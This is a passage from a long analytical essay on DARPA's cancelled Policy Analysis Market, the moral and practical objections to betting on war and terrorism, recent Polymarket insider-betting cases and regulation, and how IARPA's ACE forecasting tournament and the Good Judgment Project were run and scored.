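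The charge of secrecy was overstated. The department had described FutureMAP in its May report to Congress, and anyone could read about the market online, which is how the senators found it. But DARPA had not briefed Senator Wyden, who had already written a law to restrain the office, and a paragraph in a report was a poor substitute. If DARPA had briefed him in June, he might have objected just as strongly, but he would have done so in private, while there was still time to change the questions or find another sponsor.

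### After the cancellation

Poindexter left within a month. On July 31, The Washington Times (2003) reported that an unnamed senior defense official had said the day before that Poindexter had decided to resign because the furor over Iran-Contra had made it too hard to get a dispassionate hearing for his ideas. While he worked out the details, the betting site TradeSports offered odds on whether he would still have his job on August 31. His resignation letter gave August 29 as his last day.

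In that letter he defended the whole office. He wrote that he had been open about his goals from the start, with a public website since May 2002, and had "never contemplated spying and saving data on Americans" (Route Fifty, *In his resignation, Poindexter defends projects*, 2003). He hoped Congress would save the less controversial parts of his research, according to CBS News.

Wyden and Dorgan wanted to close the entire Terrorism Information Awareness program. They had said on Tuesday that the market was one of more than ten programs within it, and Wyden called the market's cancellation a step toward closing the rest. After the news of Poindexter's resignation they issued another statement, Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Dorgan Continue Call for Closure of "Terrorism Information Awareness" Program* (2003), asking Congress to cut off the funding in the fall. If Tether had given up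 the market to protect the larger program, he failed, because the episode gave the program's opponents a new example just before the House and Senate were due to negotiate.

Hanson writes that two months after the market was cancelled, all of the office's research was over. The defense spending law for 2004, signed on September 30, cut off funding for Terrorism Information Awareness, except for some counterterrorism tools that Congress described only in a classified annex. Tether remembers disbanding the office himself because he had concluded that continuing was counterproductive. The two accounts are compatible, since he was also taking part in the final negotiations with Congress.

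But some of the work continued elsewhere. Tether told DARPA's interviewer that Total Information Awareness "went away from DARPA, but it didn't die", without naming the agency that took it over. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that two of its main components had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research body housed at the National Security Agency. One was the system that connected the office's tools, and the other was software to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks. That body later became part of IARPA.

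Poindexter's office is connected to IARPA through other projects, but the futures market does not seem to have been passed on. DARPA had ended FutureMAP's contracts in July, before anyone divided up the remaining projects, and neither of the components that Harris identified was a market. Research on forecasting tournaments and markets for the intelligence agencies began again in 2010 as a new effort.

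The episode left Tether afraid for DARPA. He recalls that members of Congress were preparing to put heavy controls on the agency, and he credits its recovery to the Grand Challenge, a series of races for driverless vehicles. In the first race, in 2004, no vehicle got further than about seven miles. A year later, five finished the course, and the letters that voters sent to Congress about DARPA turned from angry to admiring. In 2007, when Tether was asked whether DARPA had expanded into behavioral research, he said it was starting a program, which he was still watching very carefully because it had "the potential to be a TIA".

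## The objections to betting on violence, and the replies

The argument over the Policy Analysis Market continued after DARPA cancelled it. On July 31, 2003, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz defended the idea in the Washington Post, which printed Senator Dorgan's reply a week later. Joseph Stiglitz attacked the idea on economic grounds in *Terrorism* (2003), also published on July 31. He had won a Nobel prize two years earlier for his work on markets in which some people know more than others.

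Critics objected that profiting from deaths is wrong, that payouts could reward attackers, that enemies could move prices to mislead the government, that prices could reveal secrets, and that the forecasts would be poor. In 2003 they had no large market of this kind to study. Commercial exchanges now sell contracts on wars and the fall of leaders, and one of the largest, Polymarket, records its trades on a public blockchain. Monthly trading on prediction markets of all kinds rose from less than $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to the Center for American Progress's *Unregulated Prediction Markets Create a National Security Risk and Invite Government Corruption*.

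### Profiting from deaths

In *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market*, Dorgan called the plan "morally bankrupt" because the government would have sponsored a game in which people could profit from the killing of soldiers and foreign leaders. He complained that the two professors had avoided the moral question.

One reply, from the economist Lee (2006) in *Time to reconsider terrorism futures*, is that insurance companies already earn money by predicting deaths and disasters. The comparison is limited because life insurance pays people who have lost someone, and the buyer normally needs a stake in the insured person's survival. A stranger who bets on a king's assassination has no such stake and gains if the king dies.

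Stiglitz thought the market would be unfair in a different way, by letting rich and sophisticated people hedge against terrorism while other Americans stayed exposed. But PAM capped bets at a few tens of dollars, so nobody could have hedged anything important.

Dorgan's moral objection doesn't depend on consequences, so evidence that the market did no harm wouldn't answer it. The objection applies fully to PAM's planned contract on US military deaths but much less to a contract on Jordan's economic health, and most of the standard contracts were more like the one on Jordan.

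### Taboo trade-offs

Psychologists had studied reactions like Dorgan's before PAM existed. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) examined how people react when they see someone make a "taboo trade-off", the paper's term for weighing a sacred value against money. A sacred value is one that a community treats as infinitely important, such as a child's life. Philip Tetlock later co-led the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the ACE contest.

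In their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups. The students judged ordinary purchases, such as house cleaning, and forbidden ones, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale of outrage, the forbidden deals averaged 4.48 and the ordinary ones 2.68. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all found the forbidden deals outrageous. The libertarians hardly minded them, though only 12 of the students were libertarians.

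In the second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other needs. Readers were far angrier if he let the boy die. Even when he saved the boy, outrage averaged 3.43 if he thought about it for a long time and 1.51 if he decided quickly, so the extra anger was about his seriously considering the money. When the choice was between the lives of two children, readers preferred a director who took his time.

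This fits the events of July 2003 well. Made-up prices on a sample screen outraged the senators before anyone had made a trade. The research also suggests that a longer, more careful defense might not have helped the Pentagon, because evidence that it had studied the idea for two years could have made the offense look worse. Students who felt more outrage were somewhat more willing to punish people who tolerated the taboo deals, which may help explain why no senior official wanted to defend the market. These are inferences, since Tetlock and colleagues did not test bets on war or terrorism. Their theory also can't show whether the outrage is justified.

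The taboo has weakened since 2003, at least for private companies, but it hasn't gone away. In April 2026 Polymarket let people bet on when rescuers would find an American pilot shot down over Iran. It removed the market after Representative Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, criticized it. Moulton also asked the company to take down 219 other war-related bets. Polymarket also withdrew a market on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon that year, after social media complaints reported by Responsible Statecraft.

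### Hanson's study of the press

Hanson suspected that the people who condemned PAM knew little about it, and he looked for evidence in the press. Econlib (2005) describes his working paper, *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*. Independent raters scored 396 pieces of coverage on a seven-point scale from least to most favorable. Hanson compared the scores with six signs that a writer was well informed:

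- the piece mentioned someone with firsthand knowledge
- it appeared later
- it was longer
- it was news rather than opinion
- the publication was prestigious
- the publication came out less often

All six were associated with more favorable coverage. In the paper's abstract, which the blog post *terrorism futures* reproduces, Hanson calculates that a 2,000-word news article that mentioned an insider and appeared in a prestigious monthly a hundred days later would give a "solidly favorable" impression.

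The study's main weakness is that Hanson helped design the market. Independent raters reduced the risk of biased scoring, but Hanson chose what counted as a sign of being informed. Most people with firsthand knowledge had worked on PAM, so articles that quoted them would tend to be kinder to it whether or not they were right. Later coverage may also have been kinder because critics had little reason to keep writing about PAM once it was cancelled. One Econlib reader suggested that it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea. The study is decent evidence that early coverage was unusually hostile, but not that PAM was a good idea.

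### Paying attackers

Senator Wyden asked why terrorists wouldn't bet on their own attacks, either to mislead the authorities or to raise money for more operations. Hanson answered that terrorists who bet to make money would give up information, so "we're bribing them to tell us what they are going to do" (both remarks appear in Crooked Timber's *Roll the bones*, 2003). His answer works only if officials notice the bet in time and understand it, because otherwise the attack succeeds and the market pays the attackers.

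In PAM the payment would have been tiny. A trader who put $30 on an event priced at 5 cents would get 600 contracts and gain $570 if the event happened, even assuming the price didn't rise as she bought. A group could open many accounts, but if b was about 721, as estimated earlier, traders who pushed one price from 5 cents almost to a dollar would together gain at most 721 × ln(1/0.05), or about $2,160.

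The 9/11 Commission estimated that the September 11 attacks cost the plotters $400,000 to $500,000. The British government put the cost of the London bombings of July 2005 at under £8,000. Even an attack that cheap would probably have cost several times what its planners could win on a PAM question.

The answer is different for a large commercial market, where people have won sums of about $500,000. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) reports $269 million in trading on one Polymarket contract, on whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30, 2026. A $500,000 profit is less than 0.2% of that total, although the total overstates what one person could win because the same contracts change hands many times.

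In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army Special Forces master sergeant who had helped plan the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. They allege that he bet about $33,000, at about 7 cents a share, that Maduro would leave office by January 31. US forces seized Maduro on January 3, and Van Dyke allegedly made more than $409,000 (Lazarus, *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets*), roughly what the September 11 attacks cost to carry out.

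Economists who defend such markets reply that terrorists could already profit from ordinary financial markets. Econlib's *Viscusi on Risk* (2007) makes this point against the economist Kip Viscusi, who worried that people might launch an attack to collect on a bet, and notes that the 9/11 Commission found no evidence of such trading. This is a fair reply about terrorists, but the people now under suspicion are mostly government insiders. A contract on a particular raid also pays more reliably than a bet on how share prices will react to it.

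In *Prediction Markets Are a National Security Risk* (2026), the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues that soldiers, contractors or officials might shape their decisions about an operation to guarantee a payout. Prosecutors accuse Van Dyke of exploiting what he knew, not of starting or changing an operation to win a bet. Gamblers can also try to influence how a bet is settled. Motta and Ralston, two social scientists, mention that gamblers sent death threats to a journalist who had reported on an Iranian missile attack on Israel, presumably because money depended on the report.

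The incentive objection was weak against PAM because the bets were tiny, but it is serious for large markets where people can trade anonymously.

### Misleading the government

Dorgan warned that "actual terrorists" could trade to mislead. Stiglitz argued that if trading is anonymous and few people take part, someone can move the price to create false security or false alarm. If it isn't anonymous, he argued, people who know something about terrorism will be afraid to trade. PAM's plan to let only a bank know the traders' names would have protected informants but also hidden a manipulator.

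Hanson replies that manipulators can make a market more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants to push the price toward a target that the other traders are unsure of. Better-informed traders can profit from his bad bets, so more traders find it worthwhile to gather information, and average accuracy can rise.

Correcting a false price depends on traders who can bet enough to make the research pay. PAM's cap on bets is the best answer to the worry about rewarding attackers, but it also limited what anyone could earn by making such corrections.

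Experimental evidence is less reassuring than the model. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a field experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade mostly for status and winnings they can give to charity. In each market they either bet enough to raise or lower the price by five percentage points, or did nothing. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more activity, or a duplicate on another site to compare prices with. A follow-up with a currency that users could redeem for dollars gave broadly similar results.

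PAM would have had few traders, and most of its questions had no outside price for comparison. With the liquidity parameter b at 721, moving a price from 50% to 55% would have cost about $76, which three people could have covered with $30 each. So Stiglitz was right that an enemy could have shifted PAM's prices cheaply. But the enemy would probably have gained little by doing so. Rasooly and Rozzi note that PAM would not have allowed bets on where or when terrorists would strike. Officials would also have been unlikely to relax their precautions because a forecast of Syria's stability rose five points.

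Polymarket's busiest contracts are probably harder to manipulate, though they contain plenty of meaningless trading. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets it studied as wash trades, in which people in effect trade with themselves. Such trades can move a price without adding information. But the recent scandals have involved traders with inside information, and in none of the cases below did an enemy manipulate a price to deceive a government.

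### Giving away secrets

An enemy can learn from a public price just as the government can. Neither Dorgan's letter nor Stiglitz's article raises this objection, but recent experience has strengthened it more than any other. If people who know about a planned raid bet on it, the target can see the odds move. Lazarus, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that foreign intelligence services can study trading on Polymarket and its American competitor Kalshi as easily as anyone else.

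By June 2026, suspected and charged cases of insider betting had accumulated, and Small Wars Journal's *After insider bets on Venezuela and other military action* (2026) described growing pressure in Congress to act. The main cases are below. Some may overlap because investigators grouped the accounts differently.

| Subject of the bets | Who traded | Reported profit | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
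| Surprise attack on Iran, June 2025 | More than a dozen accounts | More than $600,000 | Suspected | Small Wars Journal |
| Timing of Israel's strikes on Iran, June 2025 | An Israeli reservist and a civilian | Not given | Charged in Israel, February 2026 | Lazarus |
| Maduro's removal, January 2026 | Van Dyke | More than $409,000 | Charged in the US, April 2026 | Lazarus |
| US strike on Iran, February 28, 2026 | Six new accounts | About $1.2 million | Suspected | Fan and colleagues |
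| Removal of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei | One account, "Magamyman" | More than $553,000 | Suspected | POGO |
| Various military actions | Nine connected accounts that won 98% of their bets | More than $2.4 million | Suspected | POGO |

Among more than a million accounts, some will have remarkable records by chance, so a winning streak doesn't prove inside knowledge. Statistical tests can reduce the number of accounts under suspicion. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who tested 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and identified 1,950 as candidates for trading on non-public information. According to POGO, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that long-shot bets on military and defense contracts succeeded disproportionately often.

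It is less certain that an enemy could have used the leaks. A week before the United States struck Iran on February 28, a contract on a strike by that date traded at 20 cents, so an Iranian officer who read only the price would have put the chance at one in five. Fan and colleagues looked for groups of accounts whose trades would help predict an event within days, but found none that added to what the current price already showed. An intelligence service could do better by combining the trades with its own sources, but Maduro was still in Caracas when the soldiers came.

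PAM was somewhat exposed to this problem because officials could have traded in it anonymously. The small bets offered real protection, since few officers would risk prison for $570. Hanson later addressed the secrecy problem in a paper on terrorism futures. In *Terrorism Futures*, the investor who blogs as Peter (2005) describes two of the paper's proposals, reducing traders' anonymity and temporarily hiding some prices. Peter thought the second would be hard to carry out. An exchange would have to delay telling traders about their own trades and remaining credit, and many of them would stop trading. A market on a classified network avoids most of the difficulty but excludes the public.

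### Poor forecasts

Dorgan cited the dot-com crash and Enron's collapse as evidence that markets often fail to predict events. But every forecasting method sometimes fails, and he did not compare markets with the intelligence reports officials already used.

Stiglitz had a better argument. He doubted that the 1,000 people he expected PAM to admit would know anything about terrorism that the FBI and CIA had missed, and he thought the government should investigate any who did. A wheat futures market, by contrast, forecasts well partly because farmers trade in it and know their own crops.

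Daniel Davies (2003) made a similar point in *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. In a grain market, farmers need to sell and bakers need to buy, so both sides bring practical knowledge. On the side that gains from terrorism, only terrorists have that kind of knowledge. He also thought officials couldn't act on the prices. If the market's estimate of the chance of an attack from Saudi Arabia rose sharply, officials couldn't tell why from the price, and the CIA would presumably just do more analysis. Davies admitted in the comments that he had a hard time fitting the Iowa election markets into his theory if they were as good as people claimed.

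As Peter summarizes it, Hanson's paper on terrorism futures argues that a market could be useful even if it only distinguished one-in-a-thousand risks from one-in-a-million risks, because that would help the government decide which targets to protect. Peter found this plausible but doubted that officials would respond sensibly, since much of the spending advertised as defense against terrorism went to pork-barrel projects.

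Polymarket's record now allows a rough test. The company reported in 2025 that its markets were 90.4% accurate a month before they resolved. But always answering "no" would have been right for 74% of its settled yes-or-no markets. Fan and colleagues therefore looked only at events that happened. For 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes, they checked the price one day before the first public report. The price was on the right side of 50% for 56% of these events, and for all 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, whose dates were known in advance.

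The markets were much better at predicting whether something would happen than when. On February 21, the contract for a US strike on Iran by the end of the month stood at 20 cents, and the one for a strike by December 31 stood at 75 cents. Across several hundred groups of contracts that differed only in their deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in the prices was about timing.

The 56% figure comes from a sample of events that all happened, so it can't reveal false alarms, and a price of 20% before an event that happens may still be well calibrated. The researchers also did not compare Polymarket with intelligence analysts. Still, the results are evidence against Dorgan's description of such forecasts as useless, and they support his doubts about using a market price for urgent decisions. Poor timing would have mattered less for PAM, whose standard contracts covered three months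 each.

More accurate markets may also reveal more secrets. Gómez-Cram and colleagues concluded that about 3% of Polymarket's accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the truth. Most of those traders may be skillful, but some probably have inside information. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called it "a good thing" that markets gather closely held information. When a market is about military operations, revealing that information may be a crime.

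### The law on war contracts

The main US provision on these contracts is in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed seven years after PAM. It allows the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, to block event contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them "contrary to the public interest". Exchanges do not need approval before listing a contract, because a law passed in 2000 lets them certify new contracts themselves.

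The commission has recently made little use of its power. In 2024 a federal district court ruled in *KalshiEx v. CFTC* that contracts on which party controls Congress do not "involve" gaming. According to Lazarus, the commission then dropped its appeal, let Kalshi list contracts on how long foreign leaders stay in office, and closed its investigations into Polymarket. POGO argues that some contracts now on sale violate the commission's Rule 40.11, which covers the same subjects as the 2010 provision.

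Polymarket's main exchange, where Van Dyke allegedly placed his bets, is also offshore and doesn't check who its customers are. In 2022 the company paid a $1.4 million penalty and agreed to stop offering Americans access to markets that didn't comply with US law, but people can get around the restriction with software that disguises their location.

POGO wants Congress to ban contracts on all military matters and to bar officials and employees in all three branches of government from trading on prediction markets. Its fact sheet *Legislation Can Stop Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* points out that congressional resolutions don't bind the executive branch or the courts, so only a statute would cover someone like Van Dyke. In a statement, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective *urges CFTC to put a stop to prediction market betting on war*, asking the commission itself to prohibit military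 contracts. Lazarus wants the government to vet new contracts before anyone can trade them and to sanction foreign exchanges that refuse to cooperate.

In the spring of 2026 the Senate was working on legislation on insider trading in the Defense Department and on contracts on military actions. In 2003 two senators stopped a much smaller market in about a day, because it depended on one agency's budget. Private exchanges don't need money from Congress, and their biggest war market operates outside the United States.

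## How IARPA ran forecasting as a scored research contest

ACE asked about many of the same kinds of events as the Policy Analysis Market (PAM), but participants could not win money when one of them happened. In its first season, for example, it asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The program ran for four seasons without a scandal like PAM's and produced much of the best evidence on how to make forecasts more accurate.

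### The call for proposals

In May 2010 Jason Matheny, ACE's program manager at IARPA, presented the plan to researchers who might bid for the work. According to his slides, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* (Matheny, 2010), intelligence agencies usually expressed forecasts in words rather than numbers, relied on single analysts or small groups, and didn't measure how far their analysts disagreed. Research had shown that a mathematical combination of many independent forecasts was consistently more accurate. The two standard ways of combining forecasts, a plain average and an ordinary prediction market, had proved hard to beat, and ACE would pay teams to develop more accurate methods.

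IARPA then issued the formal call, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), on June 30. The evidence it cited included a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts struggled to beat even simple statistical models.

Intelligence agencies use the term "contingent estimate" for a forecast that depends on something else happening first, such as an American action. PAM's designers had wanted forecasts of this kind too, and built software to handle huge numbers of combinations. IARPA asked for much less, and told bidders that they wouldn't need combinatorial methods. One of its sample questions was how fast the eurozone would grow in 2012 if a certain country defaulted on its debt in 2011.

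Matheny's first plan would have let each team choose its own questions for a year. In the June call, IARPA instead required every team to answer the same questions, about 100 a year, starting in the third month. This stopped teams from looking accurate by picking easy questions. The teams could nominate questions, but the program manager decided which to use. Each team had to recruit its own volunteers, who could not also forecast for a rival.

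IARPA also set numerical targets for the competing teams. Its test team would recruit a separate crowd and use the plain average of that crowd's forecasts as a benchmark. A competing team's error had to be 20% lower than the benchmark's after one year, 35% lower after two and 50% lower after three. If the benchmark had a Brier score of 0.40, for example, a team would need 0.32, then 0.26, then 0.20.

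The contracts ran for one year, with three optional one-year extensions. IARPA warned that it would drop teams offering "only minor enhancements" to existing methods. It planned to test the remaining software with intelligence analysts in the final year.

### The teams and their volunteers

IARPA chose five teams. The winners' papers describe all five as university-based, though IARPA lists an engineering company, Applied Research Associates, among the main contractors. Forecasting began in September 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 85 questions closed and counted toward the scores in the first season and 114 in the second. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

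The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, was soon far ahead. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project's best algorithms beat the other teams by 40% and the plain average of its own untrained volunteers, who worked alone, by 60%. The government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, puts the project's lead over IARPA's benchmark crowd at about 70%, well above even the final target.

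The other four teams struggled to recruit and keep enough volunteers, partly because forecasting took about an hour a week. Some of the Good Judgment Project's lead therefore came from better recruitment. After the second season, IARPA stopped funding the other university groups, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. Some of their forecasters joined the project, which had no rivals in the last two seasons.

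Published counts of the volunteers differ widely because they cover different groups. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) write in *Superforecasting* that the whole program recruited more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions. The Good Judgment Project's experiments started with 2,246 people in the first season and 1,648 in the second. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers the 743 people whose forecasts could be studied over both seasons. They made more than 150,000 forecasts, or about 200 each, so a fairly small group of persistent people supplied the data for some of the best-known findings.

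The project required participants to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. In the first two seasons, 83% of participants were men and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training. This made them resemble intelligence analysts more than the general public does, which was what IARPA wanted.

### Training and teams

The project used the contest to run experiments. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone, in a team or in a prediction market, and then compared their scores.

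The training took less than an hour. It taught people to begin with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. Someone forecasting whether a president will lose power this year, for example, might first find out how often presidents in similar situations have lost power. The training also covered averaging several estimates and avoiding common errors such as overconfidence.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared trained and untrained volunteers in all four seasons. Training reduced error by 10% or 11% in the first season, depending on the version, and by 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three. These gains are modest but impressive for such a short course, especially since they lasted for months.

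In the fourth season, the researchers asked trained forecasters which principles they had used. Those who cited comparison classes did better. Principles from a newer lesson on politics, such as knowing the powerful players and their preferences, had no clear link to accuracy. This evidence is weaker than that from the main experiment because forecasters chose which principles to cite and may have cited comparison classes on questions where good ones were easy to find.

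Teams had up to 25 members in the first season and 15 in the second. They shared news articles and criticized one another's reasoning on a website. The teams were more accurate than people working alone, including those who could see others' forecasts. Psychologists had reason to expect teamwork to reduce accuracy, since people who talk to each other can all adopt the same mistake.

The table gives average Brier scores, on ACE's 0-to-2 scale, for second-season questions that stayed open at least a month.

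| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training alone cut error by about 8% and teamwork alone by about 18%. In the first and last weeks, training did not reduce error for people in teams. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, which could distort these averages, but when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, they found that both training and teamwork helped overall.

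### The superforecasters

After the first season the project put the best 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. Their accuracy did not fall back toward the average, although some of the experts the project consulted had expected it to, as usually happens with people who have merely been lucky. Their forecasts in the first week of a question were about as accurate as those untrained people working alone made in its last week.

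*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters' accuracy stayed high two years in a row, despite the expected decline. This is good evidence that some people are skilled at political forecasting and that a program can identify them by scoring their forecasts.

It is less clear why the superforecasters did so well, because the project chose them for their ability and gave them talented teammates and a flattering title at the same time. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts on each question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing how superforecasters would do without the title, and how ordinary forecasters would do with one.

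None of these methods protected forecasters from surprises. On the question about a deadly clash at sea, the best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had occurred in past four-month periods, and lowered their forecasts as the deadline approached. On December 11, 2011, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have earned. Untrained people working alone did better, at 1.31. The trained teams may still have had the more reasonable forecast, because a 15% event should happen about one time in seven.

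### Pushing the average away from 50%

The largest gain came from the algorithm that combined the forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues credit it with a 35% improvement over a plain average, compared with roughly 10% each for recruitment, training, and working in teams or markets. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added.

The algorithm's last step, called extremizing, pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. For example, an average forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Squaring 2.33 gives odds of 5.44 to 1, which is a probability of 5.44 / 6.44, or about 84%.

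Squaring the odds means setting *a* to 2 in the formula given earlier, which moves forecasts closer to 0% or 100% than the setting the project used for its ordinary forecasters in the last season. The government's case study gives an example in which 70% becomes 90%, which would require an *a* of about 2.6.

Pushing an average forecast from 70% to 84% improves the score from 0.18 to 0.05 on the 0-to-2 scale if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.98 to 1.43 if it doesn't. Over many questions, this improves the average score only if events with an average forecast of 70% happen more than about 77% of the time.

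There are two reasons to expect that they will. One is that different people know different things. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises her forecast to 70%. Their average is 70%. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and get 84%, so squaring the odds of the average gives exactly the right answer here. If both forecasters had read the same article, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse. Forecasts from team members who share their evidence should therefore need less extremizing.

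The other reason, according to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. If the right answer is 97%, a careless forecaster can be too low by 30 points but too high by only three. Random errors therefore pull the average toward 50%, but they don't affect the median in the same way.

This also explains how individual forecasters could be too confident while their average was too cautious. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% made soon after a question opened were right only about 70% of the time. Averaging removed much of that overconfidence and sometimes overcorrected.

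Extremizing can also make a forecast worse when 50% is the wrong starting point. Suppose an event usually happens 10% of the time, and two people with separate evidence each raise their forecast to 30%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should say about 62%. Squaring the odds would lower their 30% average to 16%, because the formula treats every forecast below 50% as evidence against the event. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) studies when to extremize and when to do the opposite.

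*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also criticizes the method because someone has to choose how far to push the combined forecast toward 0% or 100%. The project could base that choice on hundreds of resolved questions. A new program has no such record, so it should start with a small adjustment or none.

### A flaw in the scoring

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that ACE's scoring rule did not always reward honest forecasts, and that this may have exaggerated the value of extremizing. The Brier score rewards honesty on a single forecast, but ACE averaged daily scores on questions that could close early if the event happened.

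Suppose, as an artificial example, that a question lasts up to ten days and the event has a 50% chance of happening on the first day and no chance of happening later. If it happens, the question closes and the first day's forecast determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the forecaster can enter 0% for the other nine days, so the first day counts for only a tenth of the score. She gets the best expected score by entering 91% on the first day, even though she believes the chance is 50%.

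This flaw rewards forecasters for exaggerating the chance that something will happen. It doesn't reward them for pushing low forecasts even lower, so it can explain only part of the gain from extremizing. According to the paper, the project would still have won even if it gained 10% to 20% by exploiting the rule. Mellers and colleagues found that training and teamwork also helped under two other scoring formulas, although those formulas alone don't fix the problem of early closing.

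### Polls and markets

IARPA used ordinary prediction markets as a benchmark to beat and would not fund proposals that relied on them. The Good Judgment Project still ran play-money markets beside its polls, with 653 traders in the first season and 705 in the second. In Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, Tetlock says economic theory suggested that the markets should win, because traders have an incentive to correct wrong prices.

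Team polls beat the first prediction markets and roughly tied with later ones that had an automated market maker. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that in the first comparison, the polls' advantage was greatest early in questions that stayed open a long time. An agency that wants early warning would care most about that period.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining traders' stated probabilities with market prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone. The traders evidently knew things that the prices did not reflect. A government that already had a market could therefore improve its forecasts by also asking traders for their own probability estimates.

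### The claim that amateurs beat the analysts

The most famous claim about ACE is that its volunteers were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. Ciocca and colleagues say more carefully that the Good Judgment Project beat the government's classified prediction market by 25% to 30%, citing a class Tetlock taught in 2015 for the website Edge.

David Ignatius had already reported the figure in the Washington Post on November 1, 2013. People usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues as evidence for it, which compared the project with the classified market, the ICPM. Oliver, a commenter in an online debate about the claim, points out that the paper covers 139 questions from August 2013 to May 2014. Ignatius was writing only three months into that period, so his figure probably came from an earlier comparison that the government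 did not publish.

In March 2022 the consultancy Arb Research challenged the popular version of the claim in a forum post, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). The debate that followed exposed several problems.

Goldstein and colleagues did not test superforecasters separately. Oliver found that the project's side of the comparison combined thousands of ordinary forecasters with several dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, acknowledged that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion. The company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

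The project also polled its forecasters and combined their answers with an algorithm that its researchers had refined over two seasons, while the analysts' forecast was the price in a play-money market. The project's own prediction market did only slightly better than the classified one, which suggests that much of the 30% came from the algorithm. Nobody has published a test of the same algorithm on a poll of analysts.

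Oliver reports that Goldstein and colleagues suggested other explanations. The project paid its forecasters a little, and analysts may trust information too much because it is secret. The researchers could not separate these effects.

In this comparison, a large crowd using public information and a good algorithm beat a classified market by a wide margin over one season, even though the market's traders had access to secrets. That result is useful to an agency deciding how to collect forecasts. But it isn't evidence that amateurs understand world politics better than analysts do, and the comparison didn't directly measure the accuracy of the analysts' written reports.

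### Why ACE avoided PAM's fate

IARPA excluded cash incentives for accuracy from the beginning. In the June call, it allowed only rewards of negligible value, such as "certificates, medals, pins". Teams could pay volunteers a little for their time but had to pay everyone the same. The Good Judgment Project gave people who answered enough questions $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. In the fourth season, volunteers reported spending about four hours a week on forecasting, so the top payment of $250 came to less than $2 an hour.

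ACE's best protection was probably that its prediction markets used points instead of money. Senator Dorgan's main complaint about PAM was that people could profit from killings, and no ACE volunteer could. Neither the subjects of the questions nor the use of a market can explain why PAM was cancelled and ACE wasn't. ACE asked about a deadly clash at sea and a Russian missile test, and hundreds of people traded on such events in its markets, which resembled PAM in many other ways.

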